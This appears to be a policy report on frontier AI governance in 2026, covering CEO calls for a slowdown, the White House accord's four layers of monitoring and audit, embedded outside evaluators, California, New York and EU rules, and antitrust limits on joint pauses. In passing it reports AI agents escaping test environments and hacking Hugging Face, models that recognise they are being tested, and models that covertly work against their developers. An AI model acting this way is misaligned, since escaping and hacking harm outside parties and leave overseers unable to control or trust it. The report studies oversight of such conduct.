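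Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of rival companies agreed in public. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed working through.

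### Did the White House change its mind?

The events of 12 September suggest that agreement between rivals doesn't always make a warning hard to dismiss. The next day, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. He softened this a few hours later, saying "I'm not downplaying", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). By Monday he was calling the danger a hoax.

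Republicans were divided. More than a dozen of the party's lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Others dismissed the warnings as a money grab, as Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported five days later.

On 29 September, Trump hosted six technology companies at the White House, where they signed the voluntary accord. It was close to what his side had wanted from the start. On 13 September, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of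 accelerating ambition* (2026).

The accord also closely resembled the voluntary pledge President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, identifies one way it went further, which was the commitment to embed outside experts. That is a real addition, but it is far from the global safety regime Tegmark had in mind.

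### What caused the shift?

No agreed figure existed in September 2026, so one can't have caused what happened. The closest thing was a rough overlap between Musk's personal estimate of 10–20% and Hubinger's of more than 10%. Musk had given his estimate in 2025, and Cruz evidently remembered it, but it hadn't led to a law.

Amodei says he changed his mind and wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. The attack probably mattered most overall, since it also came just before the Kill Switch Act and the staff letter. Coxon's resignation then seems to have brought the subject to a much larger audience.

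At the same time, voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. All of this happened so quickly that nobody can say with confidence how much each event contributed.

The public was already concerned about AI by then. Nearly eight in ten Americans wanted the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, and more than 90% wanted guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*. But the House was due to be in recess from 17 September until after the elections, and Trump's veto could block any bill that lacked a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A consensus figure would not have directly removed either obstacle.

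An agreed figure might have helped to counter the argument about China. Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down was that "whoever wins AI, wins". That makes sense if the winner controls what it has built, but much less if there is a high chance that nobody will. But Trump would have had to believe the figure, and he rejected the companies' warnings even though they agreed with one another.

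The government did act quickly on a narrower finding. In June 2026 it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. There was no AI safety law, so officials used export controls. They could act without a probability of catastrophe because they had identified a specific weakness in a product and had a law they could apply to it.

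### Whose interests did the warnings serve?

Rivals who agree on a figure are unlikely to be promoting one another, but they may still share interests. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety as a reason to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. He also thought their caution would appeal to investors before their planned stock market listings.

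David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspected that the companies were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Berkowitz suggests that backing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that talk of extinction diverts attention from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

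OpenAI's leaders weren't consistent either. Altman endorsed a slowdown, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, has given large sums to a political group that has tried to weaken state regulation of AI. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is perhaps the best argument for publishing risk estimates, since executives can ignore an internal warning without customers or legislators finding out.

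Some evidence also suggests the warnings were sincere. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls the timing of Amodei's essay "impeccable" but considers him mostly honest, because he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, which he might not have done if the company were interested only in raising money. The sacrifice was limited, though, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

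Motives affect whether an agreed figure would persuade anyone, though they don't settle whether the danger is real, since people can be both sincere and self-interested. When the companies agreed in September, Sacks said that if they didn't slow down voluntarily, he would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, or an "election-season psyop". He could have made the same accusation about an agreed percentage. The companies would have a better answer if outsiders with no financial stake had calculated the figure, but Tegmark asked the companies to calculate it themselves.

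Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and advised Coxon before he resigned, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. The accord is consistent with this, because companies that had warned of catastrophe ended up promising to police themselves. But it is equally consistent with Trump's long-standing opposition to regulation, and he might have rejected anything stronger whatever the companies had said.

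Kokotajlo's concern also applies to an agreed figure. Companies could announce a worrying percentage together with a voluntary plan to reduce it, and legislators might decide that the companies were already dealing with the problem. In the two-developer example, neither the percentage nor the plan would change the companies' decisions unless someone penalized rushing enough to outweigh its benefits. Customers and recruits might impose a large enough penalty when the differences in safety practice are small, but if a delay could make a company lose its lead, the penalty would probably have to come from a government.

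## What have developers and governments agreed to so far?

No law or agreement requires AI developers to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems, or to use a common method to measure that risk. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring. California and the European Union have laws that require large developers to assess the risk, but each developer chooses its own method. The penalties in California's law are mostly for failing to publish or report something, so a company can comply and still run a high risk.

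### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Eight more joined them that September. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish reports on the models' abilities and limits. The tests were to include whether a model could copy itself, so the commitments partly covered loss of control. But the companies did not agree on a pass mark or a common testing method, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments.

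Biden then ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The companies' promises remained in place, at least formally. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, still lists them among the existing "building blocks" of a safety system.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds beyond which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

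These commitments came closer to what Tegmark later asked for, because a company could define a threshold as an estimate of risk. It could also use a capability instead, and the leading developers mostly did so in the resulting frameworks, described earlier. Several developers have since weakened their pledges to pause, and the commitments contained no penalty for doing so.

### Government access before release

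The Commerce Department's testing agency, CAISI, signed new agreements with developers in May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, Trump added a separate process that relies more on the security agencies.

Under a US executive order signed on 2 June, officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register,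 2026), the text of the order, rules out using this process as the basis for a compulsory licence or approval.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to those partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public.

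Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The process includes a common test, which no other American agreement does, but the test covers only hacking. Hacking ability matters for loss of control, since OpenAI's models needed it to break into Hugging Face. But the test measures whether a model can hack, not how likely it is to do so, and outsiders won't see the results.

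The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for companies. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but it wouldn't reveal the contents or when companies would start using it. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and protecting companies' intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies wanted to know early whether the models they were building would fall under it.

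The next day, officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" can't regulate such an important technology, as quoted in Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

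There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold. It's harder to see why the procedure around the test should be secret, and the order doesn't classify it.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, but it might hesitate to do so because the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market that same June. The Center for American Progress calls this use unprecedented. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month. Because the export controls had been used so recently, it is difficult to tell how voluntary this cooperation was.

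### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, deals with how companies supervise their models during training as well as after release. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

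1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and receives the reports.

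If a monitoring program fails to notice an AI agent leaving its test environment, the internal team might find the gap. If the team doesn't, the outside auditor might, and the board committee then has to make sure the company closes it.

The first layer clearly bears on loss of control, but the accord doesn't specify how well the monitoring has to work. A company that catches 60% of escape attempts and one that catches 99% could both have all four layers in place. The reports go to the board committee, and no layer includes publishing them.

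Business Standard notes that the companies do not yet have a common auditor or a single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they might fill some of these gaps. The accord leaves open whether its measures should "over time" become law. For now, a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding".

It also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own AI models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

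### What has happened since the accord?

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

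The administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

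These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promise. In January, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to find out how good the audit was.

The "minimum internal standards" could become the most important part of the plan, but it is unclear whether all six companies would adopt the same minimum or each write its own. A shared minimum would begin a common standard, while separate ones would leave the companies roughly where they were after the Seoul commitments. The White House announced no common test or shared measure of risk at the meeting.

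### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out a more ambitious plan for companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He stressed that this wouldn't mean halting training. Companies would take the time they needed to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

In the first step, every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing employee-level access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any later agreement to slow down, and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

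In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying. The steps don't have to happen in order.

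The first step has gone furthest. The accord's regular meetings could help with the second, though they cover standards, not the speed of progress. On the third, Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments respond after an escape, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

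Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a model can be dangerous while the company is using it internally, and because it may recognize that it is being tested. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model, and testers can't learn this from the model alone.

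Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

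Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified. Readers would then at least know about a dispute like the earlier one over METR's study of automated research, in which Anthropic removed the most important evidence.

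METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

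OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
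| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to help find and fix problems |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the arrangement a "pilot towards" embedded evaluation and describes the access as "scoped", meaning that it depends on what the project needs. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers need to know where the evaluators could look in order to judge a finding of "no sabotage".

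In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which calls only for an independent assessment of the company's controls, and didn't mention his pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded work, so it may still keep the pledge.

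Both companies' evaluators are studying problems central to loss of control, but they don't use a common method, and neither company has agreed to publish a probability. METR now works inside both companies and may be the organisation best placed to compare them, if its agreements allow that. No law requires either company to keep its evaluators.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

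The law explicitly covers loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one of the causes. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which is an unusual and useful requirement.

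Developers don't have to estimate a probability or use a common test. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident. A developer could publish an honest assessment showing a high risk, follow its own framework, and still comply fully.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception, and whether it does is open to dispute.

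California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct. He also alleged that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. The break-in was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

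*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts may count violations differently, and an order requiring OpenAI to change its testing would matter much more. The case also suggests that voluntary promises can have legal consequences, since a state may sue a company whose public assurances turn out to be false.

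New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped this and brought the law much closer to California's. New York's law is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. The act doesn't require a common measure of risk either.

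Other states are adding to these rules. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has enacted laws to validate AI auditors. Validated auditors might eventually produce more comparable results, but only if they test for the same things.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

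The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess the risk of loss of control for every model the chapter covers, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They must send a detailed report to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. If a model copies itself out of a company's systems, the company must report it within five days.

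A signatory also promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. This is the closest any current rule comes to a limit on the risk itself. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and may do so in words rather than numbers. Two companies whose models pose the same risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the code.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. These powers are far stronger than California's, and a government would probably need similar ones to enforce a common measure.

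### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined what he thinks American legislation should contain. Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of these proposals. In the table, the proposals come from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and most of Anthropic's own measures come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026).

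| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block a model | Lets outsiders test some models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Hosts six METR researchers |
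| Speed limit | Possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model helps to build its successor | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait up to 26, however fast the research becomes. Limiting the number of generations in this way would lengthen the control half-life that Engels and colleagues proposed, if the risk per model stayed the same.

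Amodei hasn't asked for a single percentage. Anthropic's more detailed proposal from June would require a risk report at least every six months, and tests by qualified outsiders for loss of control and three other dangers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A regulator could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, so someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

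In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its main safety policy. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

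Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. In June, OpenAI instead proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) calls this "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government stop dangerous models. All would leave stronger state laws in place.

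Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest to the White House accord. As Crowell & Moring points out, it includes internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, so companies might still submit results that nobody can compare.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as a pass, which might force them to adopt a common measure. But approval at release wouldn't cover internal testing.

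The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require an agreed way to measure them. Most of the provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028.

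If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Punto Informatico says the new Democratic majority makes a law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

### How the existing commitments and laws compare

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must do | Loss of control? | Number or common method? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
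| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies | Test models and publish reports | Partly | No | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish thresholds | Up to each company | No | None |
| US pre-release review, 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Give the government access for up to 30 days | No | Classified hacking test | None in the order |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Set up four layers of control and audit | Partly | No | None |
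| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders access and let them publish findings | Yes | No | None in law |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same as in California | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
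| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models offered in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, report to the AI Office | Yes | No | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

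## What stands in the way of a common standard?

Competition is the most basic obstacle to a common standard, because a company usually faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise about AI risk and may fall behind if it keeps an expensive one. Antitrust law, trade secrets, the fear of lawsuits and distrust of the companies are also obstacles. Most of these make it hard to agree on slowing down, but they are a much weaker explanation for why companies haven't agreed on how to measure the risk.

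### How competition wears promises down

Anthropic used to promise in its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would add a particular safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains. Under Version 3, from early 2026, Anthropic is instead supposed to make a strong argument that its models are safe. According to thezvi, the company took back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and no test now automatically blocks a release.

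Anthropic's policy still includes some conditional promises. The company plans to hold itself to a higher standard while it is in the lead, and to match any strong safeguards its competitors have unless it can't do so even with considerable effort. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In a reply to critics, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei has since defended the changes as necessary flexibility.

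The argument that a company should keep going because its rivals are more careless is sound if they really are, but any company can use it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each developer might believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. thezvi objects that fixed thresholds were supposed to constrain Anthropic, whereas a company that judges its own arguments can always find one that convinces it.

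Companies can show some restraint despite competition. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic could wait because it had a lead, which a company in third place wouldn't have.

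Some developers' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards in response to competitive pressure. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses that let a company do this if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Like other marginal-risk arguments, this one makes less sense for loss of control than for crime. Suppose Company A's safeguards keep its annual risk of losing control at 0.1%, while Company B's risk is 1%. The chance that at least one of them loses control is about 1.1%. If Company A relaxes its safeguards to match Company B's, the chance rises to about 2%, because Company A's agents can escape whether or not Company B's do.

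A company can also keep its threshold but apply it to fewer models. xAI did this with its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model works as an agent. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

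### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims in a picture caption, without citing a source, that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew.

The caption may combine two unrelated findings. METR (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies, nine of which had published theirs since its previous comparison, but it focused on what the policies had in common. The phrase about moving goalposts matches one that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used in July 2026. Axios reports that they applied it to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

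The evidence therefore better supports a count of four. That is still a bad sign for voluntary commitments, because the four include the developers with the most detailed policies.

Competition may not fully explain weak policies, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by a peer would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer has managed to adopt each of those practices despite competition, although a company that adopted them all at once would take on the combined burden.

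The most promising remedy is a conditional commitment. According to Felstead, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If several companies made that commitment in precise terms, none would risk being the only one to wait, the risk that kept both companies rushing in the earlier two-developer example. They would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, but the more precise those terms are, the more they look like an illegal agreement.

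### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, including plain agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development as one of these agreements.

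Legal commentary on AI safety suggests roughly the following scale.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk in the US |
| --- | --- |
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They share technical findings about attacks, flaws and incidents | Low |
| They agree on common tests and definitions | Probably low, but higher if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
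| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| They agree to delay their products | High |

Felstead illustrates the difference with a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but much greater if the companies sign a contract to pause. Hiring a common auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

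Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

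How companies describe an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have emphasised common safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

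A common standard might also break European competition law if it stopped companies from being safer than their rivals. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology for cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common minimum that leaves every company free to be stricter, as Anterola and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem.

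The legal risk in the US has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites the July staff letter.

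If subscribers brought an antitrust suit over a joint pause, it may well fail, because public statements of agreement fall far short of a contract. But successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each, they would lose $600 million in a year and could collect $1.8 billion. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a joint pause even if they expected to win.

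### Does antitrust law prevent a shared measure?

Antitrust law probably doesn't stand in the way of a common standard, because agreeing on how to calculate a risk doesn't delay any product. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. The Indian Express reported both statements in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

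The companies have also cooperated when it suited them commercially. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said only that his team was monitoring such things.

Legal uncertainty may still discourage useful work. An article in Just Security explains that a researcher who finds a flaw affecting a rival's model may need a lengthy legal review before contacting the rival, and that many busy researchers won't bother. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market, possibly because of antitrust concerns. This is weak evidence, since either company might have kept its unreleased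 models to itself for commercial reasons.

US agencies made the uncertainty worse. The American Action Forum explains that in December 2024 they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors because they considered them outdated. The Trump administration began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

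### What the government could change

Officials have been more willing to clarify antitrust law than to suspend it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

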